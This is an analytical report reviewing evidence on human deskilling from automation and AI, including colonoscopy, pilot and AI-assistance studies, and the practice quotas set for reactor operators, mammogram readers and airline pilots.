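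The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the gap may not be due to practice alone. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, tested 126 randomly selected pilots, with captains and first officers from both the long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance better than any other factor, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor than total experience or time since flight school. These results make age and seniority much weaker explanations for the gap. Pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, however, so other differences between long-haul and short-haul flying may still contribute.

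These results are compatible with Casner's because Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues applied the stricter limits of a licensing test. Pilots who seldom fly by hand apparently become less precise long before they become unable to land. Regulators have since used such findings in their guidance on manual flying.

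### Two colonoscopy studies with opposite results

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Hospitals that use them only on some days or in some rooms give researchers a rare chance to see how the same doctors perform without them.

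*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) before the system arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

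Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unassisted detection at a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, with the two groups matched on their characteristics. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved over time, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

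| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them | No beginners; grouped by their earlier detection rates |
| Length of study | About three months before AI and three months after | Three years |
| Examinations without AI once it had arrived | 47 percent (648 of 1,382) | About half |
| Detection without AI | Fell by 6 percentage points | Did not decline |

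About half of the examinations at both places remained unassisted, yet results declined at only one. A large unassisted share therefore did not guarantee stable results. All of these centres, taken as a whole, would have met a requirement that doctors do 45 percent of their colonoscopies without AI. The figures are for centres rather than individual doctors, so some doctors may have had much less unassisted practice than others.

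A change in the Polish patients might explain the difference. After AI arrived, more of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, and they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. They could not fully adjust for the suspension of Poland's screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The four centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The records do not include how long the doctors spent looking, so hurried examinations might account for some of the drop. The study also compares mostly autumn months with mostly winter ones, and it has no comparison centres that went without AI throughout.

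The Polish examinations done with AI add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also less than the 28.4 percent they had found before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted performance it had already worsened. But the rates with and without AI would also both be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Chance may have contributed too. Detection fell most at the centre that had started highest, at 39.7 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

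The Japanese study has the opposite problem, because doctors may improve over three years simply by doing more colonoscopies, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, welcomes its results but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors who work beside those developers may be unusually keen to find adenomas, whether or not they are using the system. If so, motivation would explain the difference between the two studies better than the amount of practice.

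The detection rate is also an incomplete measure of skill, because it counts a tiny growth the same as a dangerous one. A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more of the larger adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the group examined without AI. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per unassisted examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a real difference. Neither study therefore shows whether doctors became worse at finding the most dangerous growths.

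*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed one series of colonoscopies before using AI, another with it and a third after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. The first and last series did not differ significantly in either group.

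The trial can't exclude a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last series. The less experienced group also reached that series nearly two years into the study on average, so ordinary learning may again have made up for some loss. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline, if real, may therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that permanently stops using AI, but less so for one whose system fails for a day.

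In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about their own work, similarly describe it as a way of generating hypotheses. Their work gives hospitals good reason to measure unassisted performance, but it is weak evidence of what they would find.

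### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and trying less hard

People can do badly without an aid because they have lost a skill, never acquired it, or still have it but make less effort when the aid is off. Practice can restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs training from the start. If the problem is effort, practicing on more cases may not help, and feedback or higher stakes might work better.

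Lost skill is a doubtful explanation for the Polish results. The doctors had practised medicine for an average of 27.6 years and were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, yet their detection rate fell by a fifth within about three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help. The Norwegian results also fit this explanation, since doctors might lose the habit of waiting for the machine once it is gone. But none of the three colonoscopy studies measured effort directly.

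Another possibility is that doctors redirect their effort. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts AI to spot polyps may concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They do not think this is harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. If they are right, a test of unassisted detection will record the loss in that skill but not the doctor's gains in others.

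Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI give clearer evidence of cause, though so far over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution, and the other group solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.

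The AI group did worse on those problems and skipped more of them. The first experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on an unassisted test at the start, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The third experiment used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

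| Experiment by Liu and colleagues | Solved without AI, after using AI | Solved without AI, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test at the start | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. Skipping is a fairly direct sign of reduced effort, since participants knew there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But even if the AI users had correctly solved all the extra problems they skipped, that would have closed only about half of the gap in each experiment. They may also have thought less carefully about the problems they did attempt. Another likely reason is that the people without AI had just practised on a series of similar problems, while many of the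 AI users had not.

People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments provide little evidence about the loss of established skills. They show that people who get help may miss practice and give up sooner when the help stops. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had much less reason to persist than a doctor treating a patient. The researchers also tested them immediately after removing the AI. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether they build up with daily use.

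How people use AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent in the group without access to AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't show that hints are harmless. Those who had access to AI and reported not using it solved 89 percent, far more than the group without access, although both had worked without AI. The people who declined help were probably more able or determined to begin with, even though the easy test at the start had not shown it.

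In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They used AI more when access cost less, and those who used it did worse in the final round than those who didn't. Part of that gap may be because struggling participants asked for help more often. Still, the result fits the paper's explanation that AI harms learning when it replaces a person's own reasoning.

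People who are still learning risk never acquiring the skill. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version of the AI designed to guide students instead of answering for them partly reduced the harm. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates who had done coursework with AI. Shen and Tamkin's (2026) experiment with programmers learning a new software library had a similar result, though Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that in such experiments AI often raises immediate performance while leaving later unassisted ability flat or reduced, and that the result varies a lot with the design of the interaction.

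Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming practice and contests that does not enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them also qualified for international contests where supervisors prevent AI use. The results are consistent with these contests selecting people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. Two programmers can submit equally good work on the website and differ greatly in what they have learned. The data are observational, so talent and ambition may influence both how people use AI and whether they qualify.

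AI can also help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. With only six people, one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference. But a system that points at polyps may well teach a beginner to recognize them, whereas a system that gives the answer to a fraction problem does not teach arithmetic.

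An agency could have excellent records of its output with AI and still not know whether its newest staff could do the work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that the data companies collect on AI use show much more about how people use skills they already have than about whether newcomers are learning them. Controlled experiments can measure learning but cover few people.

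### How much practice, and of what kind

No study here establishes how many cases or hours keep a skill intact. The captains who had made 3.4 landings in a month did worse than the first officers who had made 16.6, but nearly three-quarters of the captains still met the licensing limits. Because the two groups differed so much in recent practice, comparing them cannot show where between 3.4 and 16.6 landings a minimum should lie. Researchers have also related reading volume to accuracy in mammography, but reading more mammograms does not necessarily mean reading them unassisted.

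Practice has to exercise the particular skill that the machine has taken over. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp but left the flight director on. Casner and colleagues thought this probably does too little for instrument scanning, because the pilot only has to follow the flight director's commands. None of the 16 practised navigating by beacon without the computer's help. A rule that counted hours with the autopilot off would have given most of these pilots credit for practice even though they were not practising their weakest skills.

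Practising the right subject is not always enough. Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the false readings no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one.

Thinking skills seem to need practice more often than hand skills do. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded from their 1971 experiment that pilots who have learned to control an aircraft well need only occasional practice at it, but must practise the mental work more often, however well they learned it. Casner and colleagues see the same idea in the flying rules of their own time. Pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules, as long as they carried no passengers, but they could fly on instruments,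 which demands more thought, only if they had been inactive for no more than six months. Much of the work AI now takes over is this kind of thinking, so people may need to practise it more than they expect, even when they feel secure in the skill.

Practicing on the job is risky when people are already rusty. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was fairly good. The pilot could not keep the approach steady, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found that inadequate manual flying skill had contributed significantly. Simulators avoid this risk, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that even computer-based simulators may maintain thinking skills. For long-haul pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend training in manual flying, or rosters that mix long and short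 flights.

People might also keep their skills by closely following what the machine does. A pilot can check each new course against the chart, and a doctor can search the screen herself before looking at the AI's marks. This would be much less of a burden than working unassisted. But Casner and colleagues share Bainbridge's doubts about how well people can monitor a system that seldom fails, and they were unsure whether this could be improved. Their results also depend on the pilots' thorough early training, which people who learn a job with the automation already in place may never get.

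In medicine, the favoured proposal is to schedule regular periods with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, in routine work or in simulation, with separate audits of how doctors perform with and without AI. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they had many days with the AI off, so doctors may also need feedback on what they missed while working without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions. To help a regulator choose a quota, a trial would also have to vary the amount of practice. It could assign doctors to do 10, 30 or 50 percent of their examinations without AI, give some of them feedback, and follow them for a year or more.

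## Rules that fix an amount of practice for reactor operators and mammogram readers

Regulators have set minimum amounts of practice for decades without trials of that kind. A practice quota requires each licensed person to perform a particular act for a minimum number of times or hours in every period. Anyone who falls short may not keep doing the job alone. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators and physicians who read mammograms have such quotas.

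### Shifts in a reactor control room

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work the controls of US reactors. To keep a licence active, section 55.53(e) of the *Licenses* subpart in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires an operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. At research reactors and others that don't produce power, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

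Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who work shifts all year easily exceed this, so the quota mainly affects licensed instructors, managers and others who spend most of their time on other work. A position that a plant staffs around the clock has about 182 twelve-hour shifts in a quarter, enough to keep 36 people active.

A shift counts only if the operator is "actively performing" her functions. *Operators' Licenses* in the eCFR defines this as holding a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, and carrying out and being responsible for the duties of that position. She does not have to move any controls during the shift, but sitting in on someone else's shift or completing a simulator session does not count.

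An operator who misses the quota can return under section 55.53(f) without passing a new test. She must first work at least 40 hours in the position she will fill, under the direction of a licensed operator. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. A representative of the plant then certifies that she has done this and that her qualifications are current.

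Because the quota is counted by calendar quarter, it allows long gaps. An operator could work five shifts in the first week of January and five in the last week of June and stay active despite more than five months away from the controls. That is a longer break than the one that weakened pilots' recall of procedures in the 1971 experiment.

Besides working shifts, every operator must go through the NRC's continuous requalification programme, which runs in cycles of no more than two years. It includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which operators have to show that they can perform a sample of the actions their job may demand. The eCFR also lists 27 manoeuvres and failures for operators to practise where they apply to the plant's design, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. They include starting up the reactor, changing its power by hand,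 dealing with a fault in an automatic control system and responding to a loss of coolant. Operators can use a simulator for whatever they don't do at the plant.

The NRC may let a plant replace this list with a programme based on its own analysis of the operators' jobs, but the written examination and the annual test remain compulsory. If an operator fails, the NRC may require further training before she goes back to work. Her licence lasts six years, and the NRC renews it only if she has passed.

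### A newer reactor rule without a number

Part 53 is a newer set of regulations that companies can use instead of the older ones to license commercial reactors. Section 53.780(g), in the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, requires a plant to have a programme to ensure that operators work "as needed to maintain proficiency with on-shift duties and familiarity with plant status". The programme must include steps for restoring lost proficiency, and the NRC must approve it as part of the plant's licence. Part 53 does not specify a number of shifts, though an approved programme could contain a practice quota.

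*Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule the NRC published on 15 April, amends Part 53, so the NRC had issued Part 53 by then. When the NRC proposed Part 53, it explained that it had developed the existing rules mainly for water-cooled reactors. It wanted a framework flexible enough for other technologies, with requirements based on risk and performance. These are reasons for Part 53 as a whole, but they also suggest why the NRC might have left out the number of shifts. The right number for a large water-cooled plant may be too many or too few for a small reactor of another design.

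A flexible standard could be stricter than the old quota. If a plant's operators needed ten shifts a quarter to stay proficient, the NRC could refuse to approve a programme that gave them seven. But the NRC would need evidence that they needed ten, whereas under the older rule an inspector only has to count shifts. Research has not established how much practice operators need, and the company that proposes the amount also pays for it.

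Part 53 also changes testing, requiring a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months but no separate operating test each year. But it is stricter about failure. If an operator fails, the plant must take her off duty until she has had any necessary retraining and passed a retake, whereas the older rule leaves retraining to the NRC's discretion.

The requirements are looser still at "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which are meant to control an accident without relying on their operators. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* also requires these plants to have a proficiency programme, but does not require the NRC to approve it. The NRC does approve the training and examination programmes, but there is no fixed maximum interval between requalification examinations. Less depends on whether the operator is in practice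 if the design works as intended, so the looser rules are consistent with Bainbridge's view that some failures call for a reliable automatic response instead of a skilled operator.

The older quota may change. The Health Physics Society's list of planned NRC rule changes (HPS, 2026) includes revisions to Part 55, which contains the shift requirement. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would cover existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The overhaul's stated aims include removing outdated requirements and making regulation more flexible, so it might remove the fixed number of shifts.

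### How mammography arrived at 960

*Quality standards*, section 900.12 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations in the eCFR, requires physicians who read mammograms to have "interpreted or multi-read" at least 960 mammographic examinations in the previous 24 months, or about nine a week. Multi-reading means that two or more physicians read the same mammogram.

Regulators set the minimum without knowing how much practice readers need or, in Ciriacy-Wantrup's terms, where the danger zone lies. According to *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), a report by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, they aimed to maximise access to mammography "in the absence of any data to guide selection of a particular number".

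The committee considered a higher minimum. A survey suggested that requiring 1,000 readings a year would affect about 4,000 radiologists, a quarter of those who read mammograms, although they read only about 6 percent of all mammograms in 2003. A minimum of 2,000 would affect more than half of the readers. The committee thought an increase to 1,000 was unlikely to improve accuracy by itself, and worried that women in some areas would find it harder to get a mammogram. Practice quotas in general have this drawback, because the only reader in a remote town may be a part-timer with less practice than a specialist.

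A physician who misses the quota must read mammograms under direct supervision within the six months before she resumes reading independently. She must read either 240 or enough to bring her total for the previous 24 months up to 960, whichever is fewer. A physician who has already read 900, for example, needs only 60 more.

Clinics must keep records of each physician's experience, and inspectors check them every year. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, sanctions can range from a supervised plan of correction to suspension of the certificate a clinic needs to operate. Their committee also found that the method of counting the 24 months confused staff and even inspectors, because each clinic can choose among several end dates. It proposed using the previous two calendar years instead, but the regulation still had the old method in July 2026.

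The two-year period allows even longer gaps than the reactor operators' quarter. A physician could read 960 mammograms in the first two months, read none for the next 22, and still comply at the end. The same regulation prevents such bunching for medical physicists, who check the equipment. They must survey at least six mammography units in 24 months and can count the same unit only once in 60 days.

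### Reading volume and accuracy

The evidence that mammogram readers who get more practice are more accurate is surprisingly weak. In 2004, Barlow and colleagues studied 124 US radiologists using results from their ordinary work. They measured, among other things, how well the radiologists could tell mammograms with cancer from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists scored 0.92 whether they read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year, 1,001 to 2,000, or more. Busier readers flagged more mammograms as suspicious, so they caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

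Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2005) reached a more favourable conclusion from overlapping data. They estimated that reading 3,000 screening mammograms a year would lead to 182 fewer false alarms and one more missed cancer. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council pointed out that this is a trade-off between two kinds of error, and that neither study had found a significant effect of volume on overall accuracy. Their committee did not think it could justify a higher quota on this basis.

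These comparisons are weak evidence of what would happen without a quota, because even the lowest group in Smith-Bindman's comparison, which read 481 to 750 mammograms a year, met the legal minimum. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008) did include radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms. They caught about as many cancers as routine readers but raised significantly more false alarms. Routine readers did equally well whether they read more or fewer than 5,000 mammograms a year. Some regular reading may therefore matter a good deal, while reading more than that may add little. But the radiologists who didn't read mammograms routinely may already have had less training or interest in the work, so the extra false alarms were not necessarily due to lack of practice.

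Later research has not settled whether radiologists who read more mammograms catch a larger share of cancers. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* (2022) cites eight studies that found no link, five that found a positive one and one that found a curved relationship. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* (2023) cites a Norwegian study in which radiologists who read 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year performed best, and those who read more caught fewer cancers. Fatigue and time pressure are possible reasons for the decline. The survey also cites European guidance that readers should do between 3,500 and 11,000 a year, at least seven times the US minimum.

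The kind of case also seems to matter. Radiologists read both screening mammograms and diagnostic ones, which come from women with symptoms or an earlier suspicious result, and the present US minimum treats both kinds alike. A US study reported in Contemporary OB/GYN's *more screening lowers false positive mammography rate* found that radiologists who concentrated more on screening had significantly lower cancer detection rates. The study suggested raising the minimum and adding a separate one for diagnostic readings.

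Feedback may improve mammogram reading more than volume does. England requires 5,000 readings a year, and its screening programme reduced the share of women called back for further tests from 7 to 4 percent while finding more small invasive cancers. But the programme also gave radiologists specialist training and regular reports on their results, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the quota. In the 2008 comparison of routine and non-routine readers, feedback on the women called back was associated with fewer false alarms.

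A physician who reads only the minimum sees very few cancers. In one large US sample, radiologists found 4.8 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms and caught 75 percent of those present. At those rates, 960 screening mammograms would include about six cancers, and the physician would miss one or two. She would have few missed cancers to learn from, and her clinic could not judge her skill from so few cases. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a physician would have to read about 2,770 screening mammograms a year before anyone could be 95 percent confident that she was performing adequately. At one US practice, a full year's readings were enough to establish this for callback rates but not for cancer detection. A higher quota would make a loss of skill easier to detect, which is a reason to raise it even if extra reading does not improve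 anyone's skill.

### Readings made with AI

The rules for physicians in section 900.12 do not mention AI. They count the examinations a physician has interpreted. A physician who studies a mammogram with the software's marks on it and decides what it shows has interpreted it in the ordinary sense of the word, so under this wording, readings made with AI count in full. The FDA approved the first program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and in 2005 the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council noted that the regulations still did not address such programs.

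The quota sets a minimum for the total number of mammograms a physician reads, but not for the number she reads without AI. If she reads 960 mammograms in two years and does 10 percent of them without AI, she gets 96 unassisted readings, or about one a week. If the software is always on, she gets none. She meets the quota in both cases, and her clinic records the same count. England's higher minimum of 5,000 would not guarantee any unassisted readings either.

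Regulators could close this gap by counting only readings in which the physician records her own findings before seeing the software's marks. Readers were supposed to use the early programs in much this way, examining the original films before the marked copy. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and an auditor could compare the physician's first opinion with her final one to check whether she had dropped findings that the software had not marked. Evidence from one test setting suggested that radiologists may drop such findings.

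The solution is imperfect. A reader who knows that the software will check her work may search less carefully, as the mammography experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues suggests, so she might still need to do some readings without AI. Also, if hospitals use AI to reduce the number of human readings, as Sweden's MASAI trial did, fewer readers could meet a high quota.

### The elements of a working quota

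The reactor and mammography quotas both apply to named individuals. If a clinic's five physicians instead had to do 4,800 readings between them in two years, one could do them all while the other four lost their skill. Each quota also has a defined act, a period, a record, a consequence for lapsing and a way to requalify.

| Element | Reactor operators (Part 55) | Mammogram readers | Reactor operators (Part 53) |
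|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Each licensed operator | Each interpreting physician | Each licensed operator, through the plant's programme |
| Act | Holding a licensed shift position and doing its duties | Interpreting or multi-reading an examination | Performing an operator's functions |
| Amount and period | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | 960 examinations in 24 months | "As needed"; the plant proposes and the NRC approves |
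| Record | Evidence of experience and approximate hours at renewal | Personnel records open to inspectors | Records of requalification and examinations |
| Consequence of lapsing | No licensed work | No independent reading | Depends on the approved programme |
| Way back | 40 hours under direction | Up to 240 readings under supervision | Steps in the approved programme |
| Regular test | Operating test every year, written examination each cycle | None | Examination at least every 24 months |

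The consequence of missing the quota makes it binding. An operator who has worked only four long shifts by late September has a strong reason to get onto the roster, and her employer has a reason to put her there. Letting people requalify makes the consequence easier to enforce. If a missed quarter ended someone's career, supervisors would be tempted to overlook it, and parents returning from leave would have to start again. But requalifying must not be so easy that people prefer it to regular practice. Returning operators and physicians complete fewer hours or readings than the quota they missed, but a qualified colleague must supervise them, which makes lapses expensive for employers.

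The weakest part of both quotas is their definition of what counts as practice. Pilots' recent-experience rules have a similar weakness where they count landings regardless of how much the automation did. Regulators tend to choose acts that leave a record, such as a shift worked or a report signed. These were good measures of practice when nobody could work a shift or sign a report without doing the work, but automation can do much of that work without changing the record.

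### An operator who only watches

Suppose an operator works exactly five 12-hour shifts a quarter at a highly automated plant that runs normally throughout. She checks the displays, makes log entries and hands over to the next crew, but never changes anything. All 60 hours count because she holds a licensed position and carries out its duties. After a year she has worked 240 hours without controlling the reactor by hand.

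The shifts required by the quota keep the operator familiar with the plant. She knows which pumps are out for repair, what the displays normally look like and whom to call, and an operator fresh from a simulator would not. But by Bainbridge's argument, she is losing the skills she would need to take over, and more shifts of the same kind would not help. The requalification programme has to maintain those skills.

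That programme is much better suited to the purpose. On a simulator, she can practise responding to the loss of coolant, electrical power or an automatic control system while an examiner watches. The annual operating test gives the plant a good chance of finding out if she has become a novice again. But she may lose skill between tests, and the regulation does not set a minimum number of simulator hours. Some of her practice may also become predictable, as Casner and colleagues suspected of airline training.

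Part 53 might not serve her any better. It requires a programme to maintain proficiency in "on-shift duties", which at her plant are mostly watching. The examinations go further, since they cover the abilities needed to keep the plant's safety functions working. But both sets of rules allow training based on an analysis of the job, and a plant may have grounds to drop a task from that analysis whenever automation takes it over. Operators would then stop practising the task and examiners would stop testing it, without anyone breaking the rules. To prevent this, the analysis would have to include what operators must do when the automation fails, and the quota could require them to practise those actions on a simulator for some hours each quarter.

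## Manual flying guidance in aviation

Airlines are the usual model for preserving a skill that a machine has mostly taken over, but neither US nor European rules set a minimum amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights. Both require pilots to have made three recent take-offs and landings, and US rules also require them to fly certain training exercises by hand. On ordinary flights, regulators only encourage hand-flying, and the US regulator advises airlines not to set a minimum of their own unless scientific evidence supports the number. People often say that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, which is only partly true, and suggest that doctors or caseworkers should have to do the same with their software.

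### US guidance from 2013 to 2022

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, published *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO 13002). The FAA warned that manual handling errors had increased. It was concerned that pilots who constantly used the autopilot, and the autothrottle that controls engine power, might become slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, but did not say how often or for how long.

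In August 2016, an FAA advisory committee on pilot training proposed more detailed advice. *Recommendation 16-9* called for pilots to practise hand-flying on more than the first and last 1,000 feet of a flight. The FAA adopted much of its wording in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007, 2017). Under this guidance, an airline's policy should "permit and encourage" hand-flying. Pilots should at least periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight where practicable and allowed. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and condition, and any fault in the aircraft.

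The FAA repeated most of this advice in November 2022 in *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123). It dropped the words "when conditions permit" from the sentence that encourages hand-flying, though it still advised captains to consider the same factors. It also advised airlines to plan how pilots will regain their manual skills after an absence. But the circular opens with a statement that it does not have the force of law, so an airline that meets the binding requirements breaks no rule if its pilots never practise hand-flying on ordinary flights.

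The FAA also defines manual flight broadly, as any flying in which the pilot physically controls the aircraft's pitch, roll, yaw or thrust. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on but sets the engine power by hand is therefore flying manually, and so is one who turns the autopilot off but follows the flight director's commands. Casner and colleagues doubted that following the flight director gives pilots enough practice at instrument scanning. The FAA encourages pilots to practise with every aid off as well, but under its definition two airlines could report the same amount of manual flying and have given their pilots very different practice.

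### The FAA's objection to quotas

SAFO 17007 advises airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying "unless based on scientific evidence". Its example of such a quota is a rule that pilots "shall fly manually at least 10 hrs. /month". The 2022 circular repeats the advice and the example, but specifies "validated" scientific evidence.

Neither document explains the objection to numerical targets, but the FAA committee that proposed the wording did. Its working group knew of no evidence for a specific target and thought the question should be reopened if such evidence appeared. The stated objection is therefore only to numerical targets that lack evidence. The FAA itself requires pilots to have made a minimum number of recent take-offs and landings.

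Other US regulators have been less reluctant to set a minimum without data, as with the mammography quota of 960 examinations. Ciriacy-Wantrup's argument for a safe minimum standard also conflicts with the FAA's approach, because he saw uncertainty about the danger zone as a reason to stay well away from it. Under the FAA's approach, pilots are not required to hand-fly at all on ordinary flights until someone finds the right amount.

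A quota for manual flying calls for more caution than one for reading mammograms, because it could put pressure on a captain's judgment about when to fly by hand. Suppose a pilot needs two more hours by hand before the end of the month, and her last flight arrives at a busy airport in gusty wind. She should use the autopilot, but the quota gives her a reason not to. A radiologist behind on her quota can read more mammograms without putting anyone in comparable danger. The FAA has not made this argument against quotas. It lists workload, traffic and weather only as factors for the captain to consider.

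Pilots might also practise just to log the required hours. The easiest way to collect ten hours would be to fly long, straight stretches in calm weather with the flight director on, which would do little for their navigation. This objection is also an inference, and better wording could partly address it. For example, an airline could require a set number of complete arrivals without the flight director instead of a set number of hours.

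Ten hours a month would be a very demanding quota. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight. At five minutes each, a pilot would need 120 flights a month to meet the quota. Pilots could fly by hand for longer on each flight, but not for most of a long one. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, explains that airlines have to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other. The example is therefore better evidence against a bad quota than against quotas in general.

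Research has not established how much manual flying pilots need to keep their skills. RASG-PA quotes a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes, which found that flying skill returned to as much as 75 percent of proficiency after five minutes of practice. If that is right, a short simulator session might restore much of a rusty pilot's lost skill. But a pilot whose autopilot fails in flight has to take over without practicing first.

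### Europe's more cautious bulletin

In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its April 2013 safety information bulletin with a revised version, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), numbered 2013-05R1. EASA agrees with the FAA that constant use of automation does not maintain manual skills and may weaken them. It also stresses that automation has made flying safer, partly by giving pilots more time to monitor the flight.

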